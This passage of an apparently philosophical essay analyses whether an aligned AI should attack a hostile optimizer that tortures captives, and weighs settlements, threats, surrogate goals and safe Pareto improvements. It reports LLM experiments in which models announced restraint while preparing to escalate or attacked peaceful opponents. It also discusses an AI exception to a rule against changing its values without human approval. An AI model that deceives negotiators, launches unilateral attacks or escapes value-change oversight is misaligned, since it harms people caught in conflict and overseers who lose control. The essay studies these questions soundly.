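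A captive could fairly ask why the agent's moral innocence matters more than their agony. McMahan's *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality* (2009) discusses the Rwandan massacre of 1994, when the Clinton administration worked to block efforts to stop the killing because it feared losing American lives and votes. McMahan takes the philosopher Jonathan Glover to believe that intervention was morally required. The same criticism applies to the agent if it refuses to act merely because a war would cause losses or be unpopular.

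Deontologists can answer that the captives have a claim to be helped, but not by killing other innocent people. A patient who needs a new heart has a strong claim to a hospital's care, but no claim to a healthy visitor's heart. The optimizer also remains responsible for the torture, even if the agent could have prevented it.

This answer works well when the agent would be killing uninvolved people, but it gives no reason to spare the optimizer itself, or to leave captives in agony when they have competently asked to die and cannot be rescued. It also becomes harder to accept as the number of those suffering grows, which is why many deontologists adopt a threshold beyond which killing is permitted.

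An agent that refuses to kill the innocent can still try to contain the hostile system, negotiate a settlement, or smuggle captives out. If it has tried none of these, it can't tell the captives that its duties prevented it from helping.

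## Could a settlement prevent more suffering than an attack?

Smuggling captives out would free only those the agent could reach. A settlement could help most of them, because the optimizer would change how it treats them. The optimizer has refused every request to stop, but none offered it anything in return. It might agree to a settlement if the agent offered something it wanted and the alternative was a war it could lose.

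### Why fighting leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight, even though both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two parties have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each party on average ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each at least $31.

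The same reasoning works for other odds. Let p be the first party's chance of winning, and let a and b be the damage a fight would do to the first and second party, as fractions of the amount at stake. The first party prefers peace if its share is more than p − a, and the second prefers peace if the first party's share is less than p + b. The range between these limits is a + b, the combined damage from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

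This result holds only if the parties can divide what they are fighting over and neither likes to gamble. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes an agent that fails the second condition because it values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather fight for everything at even odds than accept half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

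### Adding a settlement to the figures

In the earlier example, coexistence led to 100 units of good and 10 of suffering, while a successful attack led to 20 units of good and 1 of suffering. Destruction was therefore better when k, the weight on suffering, exceeded about 8.9. Now suppose that under a settlement the agent gives up a tenth of the good and the optimizer cuts the suffering by 70 percent, which leaves 90 units of good and 3 of suffering.

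| k | Coexistence | Settlement | Successful destruction | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 87 | 19 | Coexistence |
| 9 | 10 | 63 | 11 | Settlement |
| 25 | −150 | 15 | −5 | Settlement |
| 50 | −400 | −60 | −30 | Destruction |

The settlement is better than coexistence when k is above about 1.4. A successful attack removes only 2 more units of suffering than the settlement and gives up 70 more units of good, so destruction is better than the settlement only when k is above 35 (20 − k > 90 − 3k).

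The attack might also fail. Suppose that failure would leave 10 units of good and 20 of suffering, because of the war and reprisals against the captives. If p is the attack's chance of success, the expected suffering is p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 19p. An agent that cared only about minimising suffering would prefer attacking to coexistence only if p was above 10/19, or about 0.53, and to the settlement only if p was above 17/19, or about 0.89. An agent with a k of 100 would need a p of about 0.93 to choose the attack over the settlement.

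The two systems in the example are about equally strong. With an even chance of success, the attack would produce an average of 15 units of good and 10.5 of suffering. Coexistence would produce more good and less suffering, so no weight on suffering could justify the attack.

Even a very high chance of success may not justify an attack. If the chance is 95 percent, the expected suffering from an attack is 1.95 units, less than the 3 units under the settlement. But an optimizer facing a 95 percent chance of destruction would have reason to accept much stricter terms. If it agreed to cut the suffering to 1 unit, the settlement would again be better than the attack. The agent should therefore use a military advantage to demand better terms before it considers attacking.

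### Trading across moral views

A deal doesn't require the optimizer to care about its captives. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

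Tomasik applies the idea to a struggle for control of the future. Animal welfarists want to eliminate most wild animal suffering, deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, and each side has an even chance of winning everything. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each side can expect 50 from fighting. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as many insects. Tomasik suggests that each side might then get about 60, because each gives up what it cares about least.

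People who prioritize reducing suffering have a further reason to cooperate. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that hatred and retribution may be among the main things that make s-risks more likely, and that needless antagonism could make whatever altruists care about a target for revenge. The captives would be an obvious target for an optimizer trying to hurt the agent.

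The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) recommends helping other value systems when doing so takes few resources, but stopping if they don't cooperate. Some of its reasons, such as gratitude and a sense of duty, apply much better to people than to a hostile optimizer. Repeated dealings and reputation could still matter to an optimizer that expected to need the aligned AI's cooperation again. The essay also warns that negotiating and checking a small deal may take more resources than the deal is worth, but this is unlikely to matter when trillions of minds are in agony.

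### What the rival wants

If the suffering is a by-product, the agent can offer the optimizer resources in return for avoiding it. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians could give up stars and planets in return for others using algorithms that don't suffer, even if these are slightly less efficient. For an agent with a k of 10, removing 7 units of suffering is worth 70 units of good. If the optimizer would lose the equivalent of 5 units by using painless workers, both sides would gain from any transfer worth between 5 and 70 units.

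Payment could encourage the harm it is meant to reduce. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. An optimizer could create suffering workers just to sell their relief, so the agent should pay only for reductions from the level before negotiations began. The agent could also pay for a change the optimizer was going to make anyway, for instance because its construction work was nearly finished. Ord calls confidence that a concession would not otherwise have happened "counterfactual trust", and thinks it is especially hard to establish.

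If the rival's goal is suffering itself, the two sides may have nothing to trade. Suppose the agent wants only to minimise suffering and its rival wants only to maximise it. The agent would prefer a deal to war only if the deal left less suffering than the 20 − 19p it expected from an attack, while the rival would accept only a deal that left more. A rival that disliked gambling might accept slightly less in return for certainty, but no other deal would suit both sides. If the attack's chance of success were below 53 percent, the rival would even want the agent to attack, since the expected suffering would be greater than under coexistence.

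An agent that values other things has more reason to compromise, but this doesn't help if the rival would use whatever it received in a deal to produce more suffering. A cruel optimizer with other interests is easier to deal with. For example, an AI built to punish wrongdoers might release its innocent captives with little effect on its own goal.

If the optimizer is causing suffering as a threat, giving it resources to stop rewards it for making the threat. Suppose a threat takes 1 unit of resources to prepare and would bring a ransom of 5. On average, the optimizer gains by making the threat whenever the chance of a ransom is above 20 percent. The agent can look for clues to the motive, such as when the suffering began. If it began before the optimizer knew that anyone would object, it probably didn't begin as a threat.

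### Bluffing and private information

Two sides may fail to find a deal that would benefit them both. If both parties in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each values a fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Fully rational parties with the same information would agree about the odds, so at least one must know something the other doesn't.

The agent and the optimizer could share what they know, but each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japanese leaders had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe their boasts, and explaining how they planned to win could have ruined the plan. The agent would have the same problem if it discovered a flaw in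 the optimizer's defences. Revealing the flaw would prove the agent's strength but also let the optimizer fix the flaw.

It can even be rational to risk war for better terms. Suppose the agent and the optimizer are equally strong, and the agent makes one final demand for part of a disputed region. War would do the agent damage worth 10 percent of the region's value. The damage to the optimizer could be worth anything from 0 to 50 percent, and the agent thinks every figure in that range is equally likely. If the agent demands half of the region, the optimizer will accept. But in Fearon's model, the agent does best to demand 70 percent, despite a 40 percent chance of war. War is worth 40 percent of the region's value to the agent, because it has an even chance of winning the region but suffers the damage either way. The agent therefore gets 58 percent on average by demanding 70 percent.

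The optimizer can't remove this risk by announcing that it would lose little in a war, because it would announce the same thing if it stood to lose a lot. Fearon proves that such announcements change neither the agent's demand nor the risk of war in this model. But if the agent's own losses in a war would equal half of the region's value, its best demand is the safe one. An agent that fully counts the people a war would kill therefore has reason to bargain cautiously.

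### How AI systems bargain

Experiments with language models suggest that talk can help in some settings. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had AI models play a game in which each player chose every round to attack or do nothing. The best result was to attack a peaceful opponent, and the worst was to be the peaceful one. Mutual peace was better than mutual attack, and any attack ended the game. The study ran 80 games under each of four conditions:

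| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with non-binding messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there would be ten rounds, no messages | 100% |

Messages reduced the number of wars in which both players attacked from 27 to 7, but one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. The messages may have reassured models that would otherwise have attacked out of fear, without stopping those willing to exploit a peaceful opponent. The agent has to consider that a hostile system could attack for either reason.

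*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found less willingness to compromise. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, they announced an intention and separately chose an action, from surrender to nuclear war. They sometimes announced restraint while preparing to escalate, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. But every game ended with a winner, so the design may have encouraged the models to think about winning rather than reaching a deal.

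Models seem less ruthless when they bargain over prices. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models with private information made softer opening offers and conceded more, so their advantage didn't get them a better price. The paper also cites a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when both sides have private information, no voluntary system that makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee every beneficial trade. More intelligent bargainers would still face this limit.

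These experiments are weak evidence about a hostile optimizer because the models behaved so differently. Across all of Chupilkin's conditions, 96.3 percent of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5 percent of Claude Sonnet's. Instructions may matter too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining between firms' AI agents, cautions that how its models divide the gains reflects their prompts and may not be a built-in tendency.

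*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents can fight even when each is aligned with the people it serves, if those people's interests conflict. The paper lists private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments among the causes.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings doesn't make the promise credible, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

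No peaceful deal can enforce itself if striking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. Suppose war would cost each side a fifth of the stakes, and striking first raises the agent's chance of winning from 20 to 80 percent. The advantage of 0.6 exceeds the combined cost of 0.4, so under any deal at least one side would gain by attacking. Fearon thinks cases this extreme are rare among states, but two AI systems might face one if either could disable the other before being detected. Secure backups would make a settlement more stable by making a surprise attack less useful.

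A shift in power can also ruin a deal. Suppose the optimizer has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this century but will have an 80 percent chance in every later one. If control of a disputed region this century is worth 1 unit to the agent, and control in each later century is worth 90 percent as much as in the one before, permanent control is worth 10 units. A war now would give the agent an expected 7 units, or 6 after subtracting 1 for losses from fighting. To keep the peace, the optimizer could give the agent the whole region for this century, worth 1 unit. But from next century the optimizer could demand 90 percent of the region, and the agent's remaining share would be worth only 0.9 units today. The agent would attack now, because the 6 units it expects from war exceed the 1.9 it would get from peace.

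A promise of a larger share later would make both sides better off than war if it were binding, but the optimizer would have every reason to break it once it was stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply similar reasoning to countries competing to build very powerful AI. If people believe such AI will let one country dominate the rest, rivals have a reason to attack first, especially if that country can't credibly promise not to dominate them. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving away some of its new strength. A settlement could do something similar by limiting how fast each side may expand.

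The agent's concessions could also make its rival stronger. Fearon suggests that Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. If the agent gave up stars and planets, it could face a more powerful optimizer that still held the same captives. Finished goods would be safer to give, so a paperclip maximizer should get paperclips and not the factories to make them.

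The optimizer has reason to distrust the agent too. As Ord points out, under most forms of consequentialism an agent should break its side of a deal if doing so would have better results and nobody could punish it. An agent that cares intensely about the captives has a strong motive to break its promise as soon as it can win a war with few losses. A firm commitment to keeping promises could therefore make it a better negotiator, even from the captives' point of view.

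A settlement with a fixed end date may make war more likely. When Chupilkin's models knew that a game would last ten rounds, 60 of the 80 games ended in war in the first round. Several models reasoned backwards that attacking is best in the last round, so keeping the peace in the round before it would not secure peace later, and so on back to the first round. An open-ended agreement avoids this problem.

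Fearon's third possible cause of war is a dispute over something the parties can't divide, such as which prince should take a throne. He finds this cause less convincing than the other two, because the parties can usually take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes the same point about drawing lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. For instance, a lottery could replace the fight only if the loser would accept the result.

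Suffering is easy to reduce by degrees, since the optimizer could hold fewer captives, cause them less intense pain or keep them in pain for less time. The parties' attitudes may be less flexible. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may trade it for another sacred value.

### Checking inside the rival's domain

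The agent also has to know whether the optimizer is following the agreement. Tomasik considers sending inspectors to distant regions, but asks what would stop the local rulers from destroying them. He thinks it might work better for each region to contain members of every faction, with each faction strong enough to keep the others in check. The agent would then need to keep its own forces inside the optimizer's domain. It would be hard to get the optimizer to accept this, because those forces could also help in a surprise attack.

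Random inspections could catch large violations. If the optimizer broke the settlement by running suffering minds in 1 percent of its facilities, inspecting 300 facilities at random would find at least one violation about 95 percent of the time. But the inspectors would need a complete list of facilities and a reliable test for suffering. The optimizer could also move the minds before an inspection, or hand over a captive and secretly keep a copy.

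Ord suggests that both parties to a moral trade put money in escrow and lose it if they cheat. A large enough deposit deters cheating even when detection is unlikely. If the optimizer would gain 5 units by cheating and the agent had a 20 percent chance of discovering it, a deposit of more than 25 units would make cheating unprofitable. The difficulty is finding someone both sides trust to hold the deposit.

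The agent doesn't need to be certain that the optimizer will comply, though. Suppose that if the optimizer cheats, the agent still gives up everything it agreed to and the suffering stays at 10 units. With a k of 10, the settlement is better than coexistence if the chance of compliance is above about 14 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the expected suffering under the settlement is 6.5 units, and an agent that cares only about suffering would prefer an attack if it had more than about a 71 percent chance of success. These figures assume that what the agent gives up does not make the optimizer more dangerous.

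### Would a settlement make the agent complicit?

The settlement would leave 3 units of suffering in place. The agent would have promised not to rescue the remaining captives by force, and it might have paid their torturer. Räikkä quotes several philosophers who doubt that compromise is suited to such conflicts, including Joseph Carens, who thinks it is not obvious that compromise can settle conflicts over principles or rights.

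Moral trade partly resolves this doubt, because neither side has to give up its principles. Just as Paul can stop eating meat and still believe that animals don't matter, the agent can sign an agreement and keep insisting that all the torture must end. Vinding likewise argues that cooperation is no reason to stop defending victims of extreme suffering.

Whether the agent takes part in the torture depends on the terms. Ord notes that people with moral constraints can still trade, as long as they don't agree to break those constraints. The agent wouldn't be torturing anyone if it paid for workers that feel no pain or promised not to attack. It would become an accomplice if it agreed to return escaped captives or supply the machines that kept them in agony. If it refused every deal to avoid any connection with the torture, the suffering would stay at 10 units, and most of the captives would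 still be tortured when a deal could have spared them.

The captives who remain could object that they had no say. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect power, and the captives have none. If the agent would otherwise have left the optimizer alone, the settlement leaves them no worse off. But if the agent would have rescued them next century, the settlement could keep them in agony for as long as it lasts.

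This is a reason to let either side withdraw, as Victoria and Paul can. A notice period would make withdrawal less dangerous. In one of Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 proposed that a player who wanted to end the peace should announce the attack one round in advance. Notice would reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but it would give the optimizer time to move the captives or use them as hostages.

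## How would other agents respond to a known policy of destruction?

An optimizer would use captives as hostages only if it expected the agent to give something up for them. That expectation depends on what it knows about the agent's standing rules, which it might learn from the agent's past conduct, builders or code. Once rivals know such a rule, they will adjust their behavior to it before any attack takes place.

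### Two policies

Under an unconditional policy, the agent attacks every system that has produced extreme suffering on a vast scale, even if the system has since stopped. Under a conditional policy, the agent first offers to leave the system alone if it stops, and attacks only if the suffering continues.

Suppose an optimizer values its domain at 100 units and would lose 5 of them by switching to workers that feel no pain. If the agent attacks, the optimizer has an even chance of keeping everything. If the optimizer strikes first, its chance rises to 60 percent. Its expected results are then as follows:

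| What the optimizer does | Unconditional policy | Conditional policy |
|---|---|---|
| Continues and waits | 50 | 50 |
| Stops and waits | 47.5 | 95 |
| Strikes first | 60 | 60 |

The optimizer does best to strike first against the unconditional policy, because stopping only leaves it worse off. Under the conditional policy, stopping is its best option if it believes the agent's promise. Even if it doubts the promise, stopping is better than striking first unless it thinks the agent is more than about 74 percent likely to attack anyway.

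Both policies give the optimizer a reason to hide what it is doing. Under the conditional policy, it could pretend to stop, but on these figures that is worthwhile only if the agent has less than a 10 percent chance of finding out. Under the unconditional policy, a system that has already caused suffering benefits from hiding no matter how good the agent's detectors are, because it gains nothing by confessing. It might even erase its captives, since they are evidence against it.

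Harmless systems also have reason to worry, because the agent could mistake a busy factory for a place where minds are imprisoned. Under the conditional policy, a wrongly suspected system has time to allow an inspection, whereas the unconditional policy gives it a reason to arm itself.

The unconditional policy's one advantage is that it discourages systems from ever starting to use suffering workers. If the agent always offers an amnesty, an optimizer can use such workers until the warning arrives and keep what it gained. The agent could correct this by making the amnesty less generous. A system that had to stop and also hand over 10 units would still end up with 85, more than the 60 it could expect from striking first.

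Neither policy will deter an optimizer whose goal is suffering. On these figures, an optimizer stops only if it would lose less than 40 units by stopping, and one that values only suffering would lose all 100. The agent must then either attack or back down. In the last section's example, attacking would be the worse choice, because an attack with an even chance of success led to less good and more suffering than coexistence.

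The policy could still be worth having if it rarely failed. Suppose an agent has a k of 10, and a rival giving way would result in 100 units of good and 1 of suffering, which the agent values at 90. Coexistence is worth 0 and the war is worth −90 on average. The conditional policy is then better than coexistence if more than half of the rivals it applies to give way. But a rival that sees these figures may doubt that the agent would go through with the war, and then fewer than half might give way.

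It also matters whether the conditional policy is a threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a threat as announcing that one will do something harmful, which one would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless the other side gives in. By this definition, an agent is making a threat if it would rather coexist than fight but announces an attack to gain leverage. If it would attack anyway because it thinks ending the torture is worth a war, it is only giving a warning. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* suggests that stopping an AI from making illegitimate threats may be about as important as protecting it from them. A threat made to stop torture is surely more legitimate than most, but a rival that ignores all threats on principle would ignore this one too.

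### Why caring about suffering attracts threats

Rivals can also exploit the agent's concern for suffering. Suppose a rival threatens to create 10 units of suffering unless the agent hands over resources worth 30, and the agent counts each unit of suffering as a loss of k. Refusing loses the agent 10k and complying loses it 30, so an agent that weighs only this case complies if k is greater than 3.

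The more the agent cares about suffering, the more a rival can gain by threatening to cause it. An agent with a k of 100 would give up as much as 1,000 units to prevent the same 10 units of suffering. Or a rival could get its 30 units by threatening slightly more than 0.3 units of suffering, which is presumably easier to arrange. An agent with a lexical threshold view would give up any amount of good to prevent a single life of agony, as long as doing so did not lead to more agony elsewhere.

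The calculation changes when the agent judges its response as a policy. Suppose 20 rivals are able to make this threat. If they know the agent gives in, all of them make it, and the agent loses 600 units. If they know it refuses, perhaps two make the threat anyway, out of spite or by mistake, and carry it out. That adds 20 units of suffering, so refusing is the better policy as long as k is below 30. An agent with a k between 3 and 30 that judged each threat separately would give in every time and do worse, by its own standards, than if it had never given in.

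Above 30, the agent would do better to pay all 20, at least until the rivals spent their new resources on further threats. So the agents that care most about suffering are the easiest to exploit, and a simple rule of refusing to pay protects them least.

### Refusing on principle

Refusing to give in to threats could also provoke punishment. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann points out that a firm commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish agents that make one in order to deter others. They would harm whatever the agent cared about when it was deciding whether to commit, which here means the captives. Baumann doesn't think this rules out such commitments, and punishing an agent that will never change its mind only serves to deter others. But a rival that expected to deal with many such agents might think that worthwhile.

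Two firm commitments can also conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on AI bargaining describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. If neither can check the other's commitment before making its own, they may commit themselves to a fight. Each could promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

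The agent would also have to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann expects to be hard. Workers created just so the optimizer could demand something in return for their relief would look much like workers it needed anyway, and an agent that refused to make a deal in either case would lose settlements that could have helped trillions of captives.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that rivals will threaten it instead of what the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

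Baumann's example is an agent that decides to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The method works like this:

1. The agent chooses an outcome that harms nobody and that a rival would find as easy to bring about as real suffering.
2. It changes its own goals so that it will respond to a threat to bring about that outcome just as it would respond to a threat of real suffering.
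3. It shows potential rivals that the change is genuine.
4. Rivals then threaten to make platinum spheres. If the agent refuses and a rival carries out the threat, there is a new sphere and nobody suffers.

Suppose the agent has a k of 10 and gives in to 80 percent of threats like the one above. Without a surrogate goal, it hands over an average of 24 units per threat (80 percent of 30) and loses another 20 to suffering (20 percent of 100). With a surrogate goal, it loses only the 24. The rival receives as much as before, so it has no reason to resent the change or punish the agent for it. This is the main advantage over refusing every threat, though the main disadvantage is that the agent keeps handing over units to the rival.

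Platinum spheres only help against rivals that use suffering as a means of pressure. Neither a sadist nor an optimizer that needs cheap labour has any interest in them. The optimizer also couldn't protect itself from the agent by learning to dread platinum spheres as much as its own destruction, because the agent attacks to end the torture, and making a sphere wouldn't do that.

### Ways a surrogate goal can fail

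The surrogate goal should concern something that hardly ever occurs, so that it doesn't distract the agent from its real work. Better still, it could stay inactive until somebody makes a threat. But Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this makes the goal harder to believe in. Others learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does, and they will have seen this one rescue many captives but never show any concern about platinum. Unless rivals can inspect its goals directly, the agent may have to use real resources to prevent spheres in order to convince them.

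A rival may also know something that makes real suffering the better threat. For example, if it owns many suffering minds and no platinum, it will threaten the minds. The agent could make the surrogate a slightly more attractive target, for instance by giving in a little more often to threats to make platinum spheres, but it would then lose more to extortion. The rival may also threaten both at once to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as one on which bigger spheres are worse, so that a rival can make a stronger threat without adding real victims.

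The most awkward problem for this case arises when several agents share a concern. If ten civilisations all care about suffering and each adopts its own surrogate goal, a rival would need ten separate threats to put pressure on all of them through their surrogates, but could do so with one real atrocity. Baumann suggests that agents with similar original goals should choose similarly close surrogates, but does not solve the problem of how they would agree on which ones. Agents that want to prevent suffering are especially likely to face this problem, because many other agents might share that goal.

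Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, doubted that the change would last. An agent that now truly cares about platinum spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal. Baumann answers that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals. An agent that chooses whole policies instead of single acts could also take threats about spheres seriously without changing its values.

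### Teaching language models to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and Riché's team built a simple version of the idea into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user. In one, a fraudulent company says it will spend money spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the matching surrogate threat, the company says it will burn the same amount of its own money instead. The team wanted the model to give in to the two threats equally often.

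The most successful methods were training a model on suitable examples and dividing the task into three separate prompts. Both did far better than simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal. In the three-prompt method, the model first identifies whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and finally responds to the translation without being told that it is one. The researchers separated the steps because a model might be less likely to give in if its prompt showed that nobody would really be hurt. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other abilities and on its behaviour when money was at risk of burning for ordinary reasons.

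The experiments show that designers can produce the required behaviour, at least in short scenarios with two possible answers. They do not show that a rival would believe the agent would behave this way. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so a rival would have little need to learn what such an agent cared about before threatening it. Newer models may not have this weakness, since the model the researchers trained was GPT-3.5, which is far behind current systems.

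### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can claim the desert or give it up. If both claim it, the result is a devastating war if each representative has an army, but no harm is done if neither has one.

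| What the representatives do | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| One claims it and the other gives it up | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other |
| Both give it up | 1 each | 1 each |

The two parliaments don't know what their representatives will do and may not be able to agree on a fair division, so each tells its representative to leave the army at home but bargain as if the outcome would still be worth −3 if both claimed. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. The representatives face a choice with the same structure as before. If they choose as they would have with armies, every result is the same except that a harmless dispute replaces the war.

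Nobody needs to know how likely the war was. Suppose each representative would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other. The chance of war would then have been one in 16, and the change would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. If war was more likely than that, each country would gain more.

The agent and the optimizer could do something similar. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes AIs that bargain as they otherwise would, but agree in advance that if they fail to reach a deal, they will simulate a war and honour the result. The trillion people would then be safe from the fighting, even if their side lost territory. The simulation would have to leave out anyone who could suffer, or it would create new victims. The arrangement would help the existing captives only if the agent won.

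### Why agents might refuse an improvement

A change that benefits everyone may still fail because it can alter how the parties behave. If a failed negotiation no longer leads to war, each side has less reason to be moderate. An optimizer that would demand half of a region when it fears a real war might demand 80 percent when it expects a simulated one. The agent should then take part only if it can verify that the optimizer is demanding no more and no less than it would have if the agent had declined. Programs that can read each other's code might be able to verify this, but it is hardly possible otherwise.

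*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs of that kind, which bargain as usual but, if the result would be a conflict, look for something both sides prefer to it. Under certain assumptions about what each player believes, every player prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other side demanded. That would rule out the worst wars, although conceding everything could be very bad for the trillion people. One important assumption is that a player doesn't expect others to bargain harder against it because it is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni writes in the Center's agenda that one of the paper's algorithms needs revision because its unconditional fallback invites exploitation.

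The parties also have to agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, increased the number of improvements available by letting players pay each other. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. In the improved version, the players first commit to real actions and payments that depend on what they write on paper, then write "dare" or "swerve". This moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so if both write "dare", each gets −2. Because every payoff changes by the same formula, neither player has a new reason to dare or to swerve.

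When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different methods on hundreds of thousands of randomly generated games, payments made such improvements much more common. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on an improvement, because they could now argue about how to divide the gains. An agent and an optimizer that had failed to agree about territory might fail to agree on an improvement too, although both would usually lose less by accepting the other's favourite than by going to war.

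Well-meaning designers could also rule out these options by accident. The Center's agenda describes developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but if a war killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach anyone to ask. That exception would need careful wording, since an AI might come to describe other value changes as surrogate goals.

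### Agents it will never meet

Everyone considered so far can observe the agent or at least learn its policy. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the agent should also consider beings so far away that nothing it does could ever reach them.

Suppose two copies of the same program are in separate rooms, and each can either keep a small prize or give the other copy a larger one. Neither can influence the other, but they run the same code on the same input, so they will make the same choice. A copy that gives can therefore expect to receive. This is a correlated choice, meaning that it is evidence of how similar agents choose, even without contact between them.

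If the universe is very large, it may contain many agents that reason much like the aligned agent but want different things. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the proposal that each should give some weight to the others' values, because deciding to do so is evidence that the others are doing the same.

How much weight this deserves depends on how strongly the agents' decisions are correlated. Suppose that an agent loses 5 units by helping the others, who gain 10 units in total, spread evenly among them. If its decision to help raises the probability that each of the others helps by c, it can expect to gain 10c units in return. It then gains more than it loses only if c is above 50 percent. If the others gain 100 units in total, c need only be above 5 percent. Adding more agents would not lower these thresholds, because each agent would receive a smaller share of every act of help.

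Knutsson thought utilitarians could argue against firing R. N. Smart's weapon on the grounds that firing it would be evidence that similar agents facing the same choice fire too. Some of those agents might wipe out civilisations that were working to prevent suffering, or replace them with beings who suffered more. Likewise, an agent that destroys whatever it finds intolerable has evidence that others do the same, and some of them might find the trillion people intolerable, as the Superhappies would.

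But the argument can also favour intervention. If the agent rescues captives, that is evidence that similar agents are doing the same in places it could never reach, which anyone who gives priority to preventing suffering would welcome. Much depends on how broad the agent's rule is. Few agents could accept a rule that allows attacks on anyone with bad values, since each has values that somebody else thinks are bad. Far more could accept a rule that allows attacks only on systems that torture unwilling minds and have turned down a reasonable offer, because most agents don't want to torture anyone and some would hate to be tortured themselves.

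One objection is that the correlation may be tiny. Unlike two copies of one program, distant agents would have different origins, designs and information, and a small difference in how they reason could eliminate the correlation. Nobody can measure c for agents that nobody has observed.

Decision theorists also disagree about whether such evidence matters. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. According to causal decision theory, it should consider only what the act would cause. Critics think that acting kindly so that strangers beyond the horizon will turn out to be kind is like skipping a medical appointment because people who skip them may be healthier on average. Skipping one doesn't make anybody healthier. Defenders reply that the copies in the two rooms would do better by giving. If the agent thinks the defenders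 have only a 20 percent chance of being right, and discounts the expected gain accordingly, the correlation it needs in the more generous example rises from 5 to 25 percent.

That seems too much to ask of strangers, so correlated choice is at most a minor reason for restraint. It certainly cannot be the main argument against killing everyone, since the killing would be just as bad for the victims if nobody else existed.

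### The cosmic host

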